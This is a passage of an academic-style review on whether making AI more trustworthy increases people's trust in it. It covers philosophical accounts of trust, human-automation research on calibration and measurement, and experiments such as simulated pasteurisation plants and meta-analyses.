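This reversal is much less likely with an AI tool that reads chest scans, because the tool gives the same reading whether or not the doctor trusts it. Trust could still affect the people who make the tool. They might take more care because they know hospitals depend on it, or less because nobody is checking. Therapeutic trust therefore gives little support to a policy of trusting AI first and waiting for it to improve.

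### Trust and reliance

Therapeutic trust works on people because they can recognise that someone is counting on them. Many philosophers think this sort of relationship distinguishes trust from reliance. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down, because they relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

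Baier defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Someone who trusts a shopkeeper expects him not to want his customers harmed. If a criminal poisons food on the shelves, customers may stop trusting the people around them but still shop there, relying on security guards to deter poisoners. Reliance can therefore continue after trust has ended. People also often combine the two, as when they rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and trust his concern for their safety.

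Critics of Baier's account object that people can trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel goodwill towards them. A confidence trickster, meanwhile, relies on his victim's goodwill when he asks her for money, but he does not trust her. Reliance on goodwill therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

Russell Hardin gives a less sentimental account, in which trust is a belief about another person's interests. I trust you if I believe you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest", because your interests include mine. I can estimate how likely you are to be trustworthy and revise the estimate as evidence arrives. This account fits business relationships well. For example, a software company that depends on yearly renewals has a reason to care whether its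 customers are satisfied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves most of their interests but violates one without their knowledge. On Hardin's account he seems to be trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. The software company could similarly fix every fault that would make a customer cancel while neglecting the security of her data, which she cannot inspect. If Hardin is right about why companies behave well, commercial pressure will make AI more trustworthy mainly in ways that customers can notice.

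Other theories do not require any particular motive. According to Margaret Urban Walker, people who trust someone expect him to behave as he should and hold him responsible if he does not. Katherine Hawley thinks that to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever his reason. Philosophers have not agreed on a single account, and some think there are several kinds of trust. Anyone who argues that AI fails to meet the conditions for trust must therefore defend a disputed view of what those conditions are.

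### The argument that nobody can trust AI

In a 2019 newspaper article, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Metzinger was a member of the European expert group and still considered its guidelines the best in the world on the subject. He was objecting to the concept, not claiming that AI systems are unsafe. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues explain that philosophers who take this view think calling an AI system untrustworthy is as mistaken as calling it trustworthy, like giving a number a colour.

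Ryan develops the argument most fully. Its main steps are these:

1. Trust is more than reliance, because someone who trusts can suffer betrayal and not only disappointment.
2. Only an agent that can act from goodwill, or bear moral responsibility for what it does, can betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no feelings towards their users and cannot bear moral responsibility.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.
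5. Something that nobody can trust cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan accepts that AI meets some of the conditions for trust. People can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. These conditions are enough on what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about what someone will do. He argues that this account describes only reliance, since people also make such predictions about computers, lifts and dogs.

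Ryan supports the first step with an argument from O'Neill. Competent people who have the same evidence should reach similar judgements of someone's reliability, but they may still differ in whether they trust him. Former enemies also sometimes sign peace treaties despite terrible records of keeping their word. These cases show that trust is more than a judgement of reliability, but not that the extra element must concern motives, because people who agree on how reliable someone is may differ in how willing they are to take a risk.

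A thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani supports the second step. He imagines riding in a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light, although his wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. He feels let down, but admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no choice. His reaction suggests that people can have some of the same feelings towards a machine that go with trust, even when they believe on reflection that those feelings do not fit.

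The third step was easier to accept when Ryan was writing about "narrow" AI, systems built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Many current systems can converse, write software and carry out long tasks, so they are not narrow in that sense. But Ryan's argument depends on whether a system has feelings and moral responsibility, and a system does not acquire either just by becoming able to do more. A defender of trustworthy AI would need either to reject this step with evidence of more than competence or to offer a theory of trust that does not require feelings or responsibility.

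The inference to Ryan's conclusion is weaker. Ryan also says that people who claim to trust AI have "misplaced trust". But misplaced trust is still trust, as the pensioner's trust in the thief was. If people can misplace trust in AI, they can trust it, and Ryan's objection would be the normative claim that they should not. That claim leaves open whether better systems attract more misplaced trust.

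Ryan's practical worry is that manufacturers could avoid responsibility by blaming their products, for example when faulty software makes a self-driving car crash. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, similarly warns that treating AI systems as trustworthy agents may direct moral and legal scrutiny away from the people who design and run them. The danger is plausible, but the word "trustworthy" alone may not create it. People speak of trusting a bridge without excusing its engineers when it collapses, though it is easier to blame a system that seems to make its own decisions.

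### Replies and what they imply for the premise

One reply is that people who say they trust AI really trust the people behind it. Joanna Bryson argues that when an AI system causes damage, society should hold its human makers to account. Ryan agrees that people can trust companies. He thinks users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud.

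On this view, the premise should be that making companies and regulators more trustworthy leads people to trust them and therefore use their AI. A more accurate product would increase trust only if people took it as evidence that its maker is trustworthy. This evidence could be weak, because a dishonest company may be technically excellent. Metzinger thought reliable AI would help such a company behave unethically more effectively.

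In *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI*, Rieder, Simon and Wong go further and call for a trustworthy AI culture. According to Freiman, they argue that people can sensibly trust AI only if what they trust includes human agents, and that safe products are not enough without public involvement in the surrounding institutions. If so, a company could meet every technical requirement in the guidelines and still not give people sufficient reason to trust it.

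Another reply is to adopt a thinner notion of trust that fits machines. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a doctor's trust in a medical AI system as a willingness to rely on it without seeking further information about its abilities. At first the doctor relies on the system while watching how it performs, and she revises her opinion after each success or failure. She trusts it only once she stops checking. This definition requires no goodwill from the system, so the premise makes sense and researchers can test it. It also implies that the connection between trustworthiness and trust may weaken over time, because a doctor who stopped checking after good performance may not notice if the system later gets worse and may go on trusting it.

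Zanotti and colleagues object that this definition makes trustworthy AI hard to distinguish from reliable AI. They propose that trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. Both involve vulnerability and uncertainty, and both require more than reliability. Trust between people may also require goodwill or moral obligation, whereas trust in AI also requires qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They argue that the proposal is useful because only one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines concerns technical performance.

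Their main example does not fully support the distinction. A skin-cancer system that often fails on dark skin is unfair, but it is also unreliable for the patients concerned. Their other examples are harder to reduce to reliability. In one, an opaque system makes a wrong diagnosis and nobody can identify who is responsible. Even so, on this account a company could make a system more trustworthy by improving something its users do not care about, and the premise would fail for that improvement.

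A third reply starts from how people treat AI. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that machines can appear to people as "quasi-others" and so receive "quasi-trust", whatever their real abilities. When psychologists ask people about their trust in machines, they get meaningful answers, including about a machine's sincerity and ethics. Other defenders of trustworthy AI, whom Freiman cites, point out that people also speak of trusting prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. None of this refutes Ryan, because people can be wrong about what a machine is. Everyday speech is also a poor guide because, as Zanotti and colleagues observe, people use "trust" and "rely on" interchangeably and can speak of trusting a bathroom scale and relying on a cardiologist.

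For the causal premise, however, people's attitudes matter more than whether those attitudes count as trust. Freiman expects policymakers and engineers to keep saying "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers recommend. Even if they switched to Ryan's alternative, "reliable AI", a hospital would still need to know whether a more accurate tool would make its doctors more willing to depend on it, and whether they would then use it.

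## How human-automation research defines and measures trust

Engineers and psychologists began studying trust in machines in the 1980s because automatic controllers were running parts of factories, power plants and aircraft, and people who had once done the work by hand now supervised the machines. Supervisors have to decide when to leave the controller alone and when to take over. They can rarely understand the whole system, and Lee and See argue that trust guides their decisions when full understanding is impractical.

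*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study devoted to trust in automation to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how people come to trust decision aids. Muir gave the example of cash machines, which some bank customers used and others did not. The machines were the same for everyone, so the difference had to come from the customers, and Muir proposed that it was trust. But the example doesn't show that trust was the cause, since a customer who avoids the machine may just prefer talking to a cashier.

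*Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation* (Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues) explains that measuring trust improves predictions of a machine's use only if trust depends on more than the machine's reliability. If trust simply followed reliability, researchers could predict use from reliability alone. The field has therefore assumed from the start that trustworthiness does not fully determine trust, though it may still have a large effect.

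Muir's 1994 definition of trust includes this assumption. Borrowing from the sociologist Bernard Barber, she defined trust as three expectations: that a machine will keep behaving as it has (persistence), that it will do its job well (competence), and that it will carry out the duties people have given it (responsibility). She added that trust is "related to, but is not necessarily isomorphic with" objective measures of these properties, meaning that it may not match them exactly.

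*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* expresses the definition as a sum of the three expectations and suggests that multiplying them might be more accurate. Suppose a doctor rates a diagnostic tool 0.9 for persistence, 0.9 for competence and 0 for responsibility, because she thinks its maker designed it to deny patients treatment. The sum is 1.8 out of a possible 3, which suggests moderate trust, but the product is 0. A company can therefore make up for bad intentions with accuracy if the sum is right, but not if the product is.

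### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises abuse as designers deploying automation that users cannot effectively monitor or manage.

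The tool that reads chest scans is right on 97.5% of adults' scans but only 60% of children's. A doctor misuses it if she accepts its readings of children's scans without checking them. She disuses it if she ignores its readings of adults' scans, where it is more accurate than she is. A hospital abuses it if managers dismiss half the doctors and leave each remaining doctor with more readings than one person could check.

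Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, trace misuse to automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct, possibly because this takes less effort than thinking the case through. Complacency is poor monitoring. Both tend to increase under a heavy workload. Disuse is more likely when people expect a machine to do very well and then see it make unexpected errors, or when they have more confidence in themselves than in the machine.

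Miscalibrated trust does not explain every case of misuse, disuse and abuse, although *The User-In-Context Framework* attributes all three to it. An overworked doctor may accept readings she doubts because she has no time to check them, and managers can overload her however much anyone trusts the technology. Low trust can also be accurate. Wong and colleagues describe medical software that warns about prescriptions so often, and so indiscriminately, that doctors override many of the warnings. A doctor who thinks most of them are useless may be right, although she will sometimes override one that matters.

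### Lee and See's model

Lee and See's 2004 model connects these behaviours to trust. People who judge a machine by its performance, process and purpose can infer one from another. A doctor who sees a tool read scans correctly may conclude that it looks at the right part of the image, and an engineer who knows how the tool works can estimate how well it will perform.

Trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. Lee and See think this helps explain why trust in automation seems robust in some studies and delicate in others. The basis of trust can also change over time. In the mills that Zuboff studied, operators' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on faith.

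The model turns Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence from beliefs to behaviour into a loop, because relying on a machine gives the operator new information about it. An operator who has switched the machine off gets little of that information. If its maker then corrects the fault that made her stop using it, she may never find out, and her trust will stay low.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

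Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and a machine's performance, from resolution, how finely that trust varies with the machine's capability. Suppose three doctors each try four diagnostic tools and give each tool a trust score from 0 to 100, where a perfectly calibrated score equals the tool's percentage accuracy.

| Tool's accuracy | Dr Ahmed's trust | Dr Brown's trust | Dr Costa's trust |
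|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 74 | 70 |
| 70% | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| 80% | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| 90% | 90 | 76 | 100 |

Ahmed has good calibration and good resolution. Brown's average trust score is 75, the same as the tools' average accuracy, but her resolution is poor. Her trust rises by only 2 points as accuracy rises by 30, so she overtrusts the worst tool by 14 points and undertrusts the best by 14. Costa overtrusts every tool by 10 points, but her trust rises by 30 points, as much as accuracy does.

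Brown's scores differ from the tools' accuracy by 9.5 points on average and Costa's by 10, so by that measure they are about equally miscalibrated. Yet Costa's scores fit the premise that trust rises when trustworthiness rises much better than Brown's do, because that premise is about resolution. So a study can find that people are badly calibrated without refuting the premise, or that their average trust is about right without supporting it.

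Specificity is how closely trust is tied to one function of a machine or one period of time. If a doctor gives the chest-scan tool a trust score of 90, her trust matches its overall accuracy, but she overtrusts it by 30 points on children's scans and undertrusts it by 7.5 points on adults'. With more functional specificity, she would trust it less on children's scans and more on adults'. With more temporal specificity, her trust would also fall in a week when a faulty scanner produced blurred images, and recover afterwards.

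Outside invented examples, researchers seldom measure trust and capability on the same scale. Wong and colleagues draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with actual trustworthiness on one axis and perceived trustworthiness on the other, both from 0 to 1. A researcher can put accuracy on a 0-to-1 scale, but it is unclear whether a score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire is too much trust for a tool that is right 80% of the time. It is easier to show that someone's trust should have risen or fallen than to show that its level was correct.

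### Differences between people and situations

In a 2015 review of 127 studies of people using automated systems, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, task difficulty and the person's mood. Learned trust is based at first on the system's reputation and the person's experience with similar systems, and changes as the person uses the system.

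Muir's bank customers might have avoided the cash machine for any of these reasons. One customer might be wary of all machines, another might see a stranger standing behind her in the dark, and a third might remember a similar machine that swallowed her card. A more reliable machine would mainly affect learned trust, and only in customers who used it or heard about it.

Lee and See report examples of such differences. Finnish, Swedish and Icelandic customers all trusted an online shop with a simple design, but when the design was complex, the Finns were the most wary and the Icelanders the most trusting. In another study, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, perhaps because the pilots were used to it. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* predicts that differences between people will grow as automation becomes more intelligent and trust in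 it becomes more like trust in a person.

Trusting people are not necessarily careless. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. If so, the people who trust machines most readily may also be those whose trust depends most on trustworthiness, but the experiment's result was unexpected and needs more research.

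### Questionnaires

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a questionnaire that is still widely used. They collected words that people associate with trust, had participants judge how closely the words were related, and grouped them statistically. This produced twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People rate how well each statement describes their impression of the system. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so someone with no opinion of the system has no clear place on it.

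Chien and colleagues criticise the questionnaire for measuring trust in automation without reference to an actual system. They pooled 110 items from this and other questionnaires and, with the help of 45 participants, classed 40 of the items as suited only to a specific system. Someone's trust in automation in general may be a poor predictor of whether she would depend on a particular tool.

A worse problem for the premise is that many questionnaires, including the one for the AI fact-checking system, mix trust with perceived trustworthiness. Jian's statements include both "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reprints an older questionnaire with items about cash machines, video recorders and library catalogues. One item under the heading "Trust" is about whether searching a card catalogue by hand is "more reliable" than using a computer.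 An item under "Reliance" is about whether automated devices have made work easier, which is an opinion, not a behaviour.

Mixing items about reliability with items about willingness to depend on a system can make trust appear to increase with trustworthiness even when that willingness hasn't changed. Suppose a questionnaire has equal numbers of both kinds of item, and a developer makes the system more accurate. Users notice and rate its reliability 2 points higher, but they are no more willing to depend on it than before. Their average score still rises by 1 point, and the researcher reports that greater reliability increased trust.

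Correlations can mislead in the same way. Suppose people's opinions of a system's reliability are unrelated to their willingness to depend on it, and both vary equally from person to person. A "trust" score that averages the two will still correlate at about 0.71 (1 ÷ √2) with perceived reliability, because perceived reliability makes up half of the score. Scoring the items separately removes this overlap but may not distinguish the two attitudes. In one experiment from 2026, ratings of trust and of trustworthiness correlated at 0.93. The questionnaire cannot show whether people's trust follows their judgement of a system that closely or whether they give similar answers because the questions sound alike.

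*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) relies entirely on self-report. In this survey, 342 people in South Korea each chose an AI system they had used and rated its accuracy, their trust in it, the calibration of their trust and their reliance on it. People who thought the system more accurate tended to trust it more (standardised coefficient 0.49). But a person who badly overtrusts a system will probably also believe that it is accurate and that she trusts it the right amount. Rehman acknowledges this problem and says that measuring real calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

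### Behaviour as a measure

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists behavioural measures such as agreement with advice, decision time, and how much people delegate to a system. These measures rest on the assumption that people who trust a system follow it more and check it less.

Agreement with advice is easy to count but hard to interpret, because people can agree with a tool without relying on it. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of scans, the tool is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will give the same answer on 74% of scans (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) even if she never looks at the tool's readings. With a tool that is right on only 70%, agreement falls to 62%. A researcher comparing the two tools might conclude that the doctor trusts the more accurate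 one more, even though she ignored both.

How often the doctor switches after seeing advice is a better measure. She first gives her own answer, then sees the tool's reading and may change her mind. Over 100 scans, she and the 90% tool will initially disagree on about 26. If she switches on 13 of these, her switching rate is 50%. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far she moves towards the advice. If she first estimates 40, the tool gives 60 and she settles on 50, she has moved halfway.

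A switching rate does not measure whether she switched on the right scans. The tool will be right on about 18 of the 26 disagreements, and she will be right on the other 8. If she switches to the correct reading all 13 times, her accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. If she instead switches on 5 scans where the tool is right and all 8 where it is wrong, it falls to 77%.

Monitoring is how often someone checks a system's work, for example by opening the original image before accepting a reading. Checking less often can be a sign of trust, but also of tiredness or lack of time. Physiological measures have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues report that lower skin conductance accompanies greater trust in automation, but it also suggests lower mental effort and arousal, which an easy task alone could produce. However, researchers can follow physiological measures from moment to moment, whereas a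 questionnaire records trust only at the time someone answers it.

People can respond differently to an alarm and to its absence, and a single score for trust would hide this difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a tool correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 90 healthy patients. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Only half of its 180 alarms are correct, but when it raises no alarm it is right almost 99% of the time (810 of 820). A doctor would be sensible to check every alarm and, when there is no alarm, to accept the result in most cases. Drnec and colleagues report that false alarms make people less ready to act on alarms, while missed hazards make them monitor the system more often.

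### When the measures disagree

The same person can seem trusting by one measure and distrustful by another. Imagine a doctor who rates her trust in an AI tool for reading scans at 2 out of 7, but has 300 scans to finish before evening. When she and the tool disagree, she nearly always adopts its reading, and she rarely opens the original image. Her rating would lead us to expect disuse, but her behaviour suggests misuse. A colleague with more time rates the tool at 6 out of 7 but still reads every scan herself, because she trusts her own judgment even more.

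Drnec and colleagues found earlier studies in which people reported high trust in automation and then chose manual control. In others, people reported low trust but over-relied on poor automation, particularly under a heavy workload. Drnec and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot predict what people will do from their level of trust, and that those who want to prevent accidents should study people's decisions directly. This advice is reasonable for designing a cockpit, but it does not help anyone test the premise, which is partly about trust itself.

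Research on software development has often treated behaviour as if it were trust. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept code from an AI assistant. Employees of companies with a commercial interest in wider adoption co-wrote some of these studies. Many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway, so a high acceptance rate may reflect deadlines or convenience rather than trust. It also doesn't show whether the code was worth accepting.

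### Trust that fits the system

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want trust to match what a system can do, whereas most guidelines aim to increase trust. These researchers therefore count a fall in trust as a success when people have been overtrusting. Wong and colleagues warn that overtrust can be fatal. Muir's 1987 recommendations included making a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive and correcting users' unrealistic expectations of it.

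Increasing trust and calibrating it can be conflicting aims even when a system improves. Suppose doctors give a tool a trust score of 95 when its accuracy is only 80%. The maker raises the accuracy to 90% and publishes the results of an honest test, and the doctors lower their score to 90. They now trust the tool less even though it has become more trustworthy, contrary to the premise that greater trustworthiness increases trust. But their trust is better calibrated, since the gap between their score and the tool's accuracy has fallen from 15 points to zero.

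The contrast is not absolute. Li and colleagues want people's trust to match the state of the technology, but they also hope that research on trust will increase public acceptance of AI. Researchers can pursue both goals if people trust AI too little to begin with. If people already trust it too much, researchers have to choose one goal over the other.

### A test for warranted trust

Matching levels of trust and capability do not show that one caused the other. Brown gave the 80%-accurate tool a score of 75, which was fairly close, but she gave the same score to a tool that was right on only 70% of scans. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust is to change the system's trustworthiness and see whether trust changes.

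In a simple version, a researcher randomly assigns doctors to a tool that is right on 90% of scans or one that is right on 70%. The tools look identical, and the doctors learn the correct diagnosis after each scan. If average trust is 85 in the first group and 65 in the second, the difference in accuracy caused a 20-point difference in trust. If average trust is 80 in both groups, the doctors' trust comes from something else, such as the interface or the hospital's reputation.

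This is also the right kind of test for the premise, because it shows whether improving a system increases trust and by how much. The result depends on what the doctors can observe. If they don't see the correct diagnoses, they might trust both tools equally because they can't tell them apart, and the researcher would learn only that accuracy doesn't affect trust when it is hidden. The result also describes the group as a whole, so some doctors may have responded strongly and others not at all. Finally, trust can be warranted and still be too high, as Costa's was.

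Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers typically test whether trust depends on trustworthiness by changing a tool's trustworthiness and measuring reliance. If they measure reliance by how often people agree with the tool, they may find an effect where there is none, because people agree more often with an accurate tool by coincidence alone. Even if they measure how often people switch to the tool's answer, they learn only whether trustworthiness affects behaviour, and need a separate measure to learn whether trust does.

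### When nobody knows the right answer

Calibrating trust requires a standard to compare it with. For a chest scan, later tests may show whether the reading was right. Benk and Sokol object that many decisions on which people now consult AI have no right answer to check against.

They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips and injures her head. If the question was which path is shorter, she was right to trust the tool. But asking whether her trust was calibrated does not settle whether she cared more about safety or would have done better to wait for the fog to clear.

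Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, in which the options and their possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, in which some of them are unknown or unknowable and people may not even be sure what they want. The idea of calibration came from research on operators of industrial systems, whose problems were fairly well defined. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, policing, investment and the use of chatbots for personal and legal advice. To score people's answers, they often turn large-world problems into small-world ones, so their results may not apply to the original problems.

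The standard people use to judge advice can also change. A person who talks to an AI system about changing careers may come away wanting different things from a job, which will affect whether she thinks the advice was good. Delegating a decision to AI is only one way of coping with uncertainty. She could also follow a rule or proceed in small steps, and a study that records only whether she accepted the advice will miss these alternatives.

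Benk and Sokol discuss one reply, that calibration needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues have defined reliance using statistical decision theory, which compares a person's choices with the best a rational decision-maker could do with the same information. Suppose a hiker must choose between a left path that takes 40 minutes with a 5% risk of injury and a right path that takes 70 minutes with a 1% risk. If she considers an injury as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, she should go right, because the expected loss is 80 minutes (70 + 0.01 × 1,000) instead of 90 (40 + 0.05 × 1,000). If she considers it only as bad as losing 500 minutes, she should go left, because the expected loss is 65 minutes instead of 75. Each hiker has a right choice, which depends on how bad she considers an injury.

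Benk and Sokol respond that this works only once the problem is settled, with known outcomes and fixed preferences. They are right that a formula cannot identify a risk nobody has thought of or determine how much the hiker should mind an injury. But the reply does extend calibration to people who want different things, provided they know what they want. Jacovi and colleagues' test also doesn't require a right answer to every question. A researcher who cannot say which path a hiker should take can still give some hikers a tool with an outdated map and see whether they trust it less.

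## Evidence that trust follows performance

The best evidence for the premise comes from experiments in which researchers change how well a machine works and measure how people's trust changes. These experiments test the claim that greater trustworthiness usually makes trust more likely, not the stricter claims that it is necessary or sufficient for trust.

### Running a simulated dairy

Many of the early experiments put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the version that Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used in research published in 1996. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that reaches 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk flows back to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can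 either set the pump's speed manually or leave it to an automatic controller.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an influential experiment that John Lee and Moray published in 1992, which used a similar plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

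Trust fell after a fault and then recovered over several trials, though not to its earlier level. According to Jieun Lee, it could begin to recover even while a fault continued. This is compatible with the premise, even though the pump had not improved. An operator who has learned that a pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for less, so she has good reason to trust it more than she did when the fault first surprised her.

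*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. This suggests that faults didn't lower trust simply by putting operators in a bad mood, which would probably have reduced their trust in the whole plant.

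Jieun Lee's replication gave weaker results. She gave students nine versions of the plant, combining three pumps with three displays. One pump and one display were accurate, and the others were faulty. On a 100-point scale, average trust in the pump was 83 when the display was accurate and 75 when it had random errors. Errors in the pump had no detectable effect on overall trust. But she could analyse only nine of the twelve students, because the other three let the plant crash, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in so small a group. The pump's faults were also mild, since students pasteurised 88% of the milk on average even in the worst condition.

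### From trust to use

The pasteurisation experiments also tested whether trust affects use. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use. Operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

John Lee found in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) that he could predict operators' choices better by considering their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. Trust explains only part of this, because the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which they had whether or not a pump was working.

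Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, expressed the relationship between performance, trust and use in equations. Leaving out random variation, trust changes at each step as follows:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × perceived performance

The number *s* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes trust change faster. Gao and Lee used 0.5, which had fitted earlier data from a similar task. Suppose an operator's trust in an automatic pump is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fault cuts its perceived performance from 0.9 to 0.3. Her trust falls to 0.6 after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.375 after three. If an engineer then repairs the pump, her trust rises to about 0.64, 0.77 and 0.83 over the next three steps.

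In the model, she takes over from the automation when her self-confidence exceeds her trust by more than a threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27. She hands control back when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than the same amount. If her self-confidence stays at 0.7, she takes over after the third faulty step, when the gap is 0.325. But she does not hand control back after the repair, because even if her trust returns to 0.9, it is only 0.2 above her self-confidence. A colleague with a self-confidence of 0.5 never takes over, because her trust cannot fall below 0.3. The same fault can therefore have a temporary effect on trust and a lasting effect on use, or no effect on use.

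Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice plant. As faults in the automatic control grew, more people switched to manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in their use of automation. But Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these data, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

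The researchers decided when faults would occur, so these experiments could show that faults caused trust to fall. They didn't control trust directly, so the evidence that lower trust caused operators to take over is weaker. A fault also threatens the plant's output, and an operator might take over for that reason however much she trusted the pump.

### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average size of an effect. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, analysed correlations from 10 studies and experimental results from 11. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work from robots to automation in general, using 16 studies for correlations and 30 for comparisons between groups or conditions.

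| Influence on trust | Average correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots (2011)** | | |
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| **Automation (2016)** | | |
| All factors | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The automation | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.16 | 0.49 |

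The last column gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much trust varies from person to person. The figures for automation are Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. Suppose one group works with a good robot and another with a bad one, and average trust is 0.71 standard deviations higher in the first group. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group trusts the robot more than about 76% of people in the second group do. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

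A correlation of 0.34 between a robot's performance and people's trust is between medium and large by the same conventions, but performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). Improving a robot could still increase trust, just as a medicine can help nearly everyone who takes it even if most of the differences in people's health have other causes.

The overall figures, such as 0.71 for robots, pool every factor that the researchers studied, so they don't estimate how much performance affects trust. The figures for performance itself are better evidence, and they support the premise. But the 0.71 for performance comes from only two experiments. These had similar results and involved 554 people, but Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that so few studies might not give a stable estimate. Almost all the studies also measured trust just once, by asking people about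 it after they had dealt with a robot, so they provide little evidence about whether trust adjusts as a robot improves or deteriorates.

A robot's other attributes, such as its personality and how human it looks, had almost no correlation with trust, but in experiments they had a nearly medium effect on it. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, similarly found that an AI system's reliability predicted trust, but so did its resemblance to a person and other factors unrelated to its performance. The systems included chatbots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no physical form. The article suggests that designers could use such findings to raise or lower people's trust as required. A company could therefore increase trust by making its product more reliable or, perhaps much more cheaply, by giving it a friendlier face.

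### Aids that improve or deteriorate

Later experiments changed a system's reliability while people were using it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Pop and colleagues that used a simulated X-ray task. The automated aid's reliability rose from 60% to 80%, fell from 100% to 80%, or stayed at 80%. People adjusted their estimates of its reliability when its performance changed, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the changes. This supports the second link in the guidelines' argument, that people notice when a system is trustworthy.

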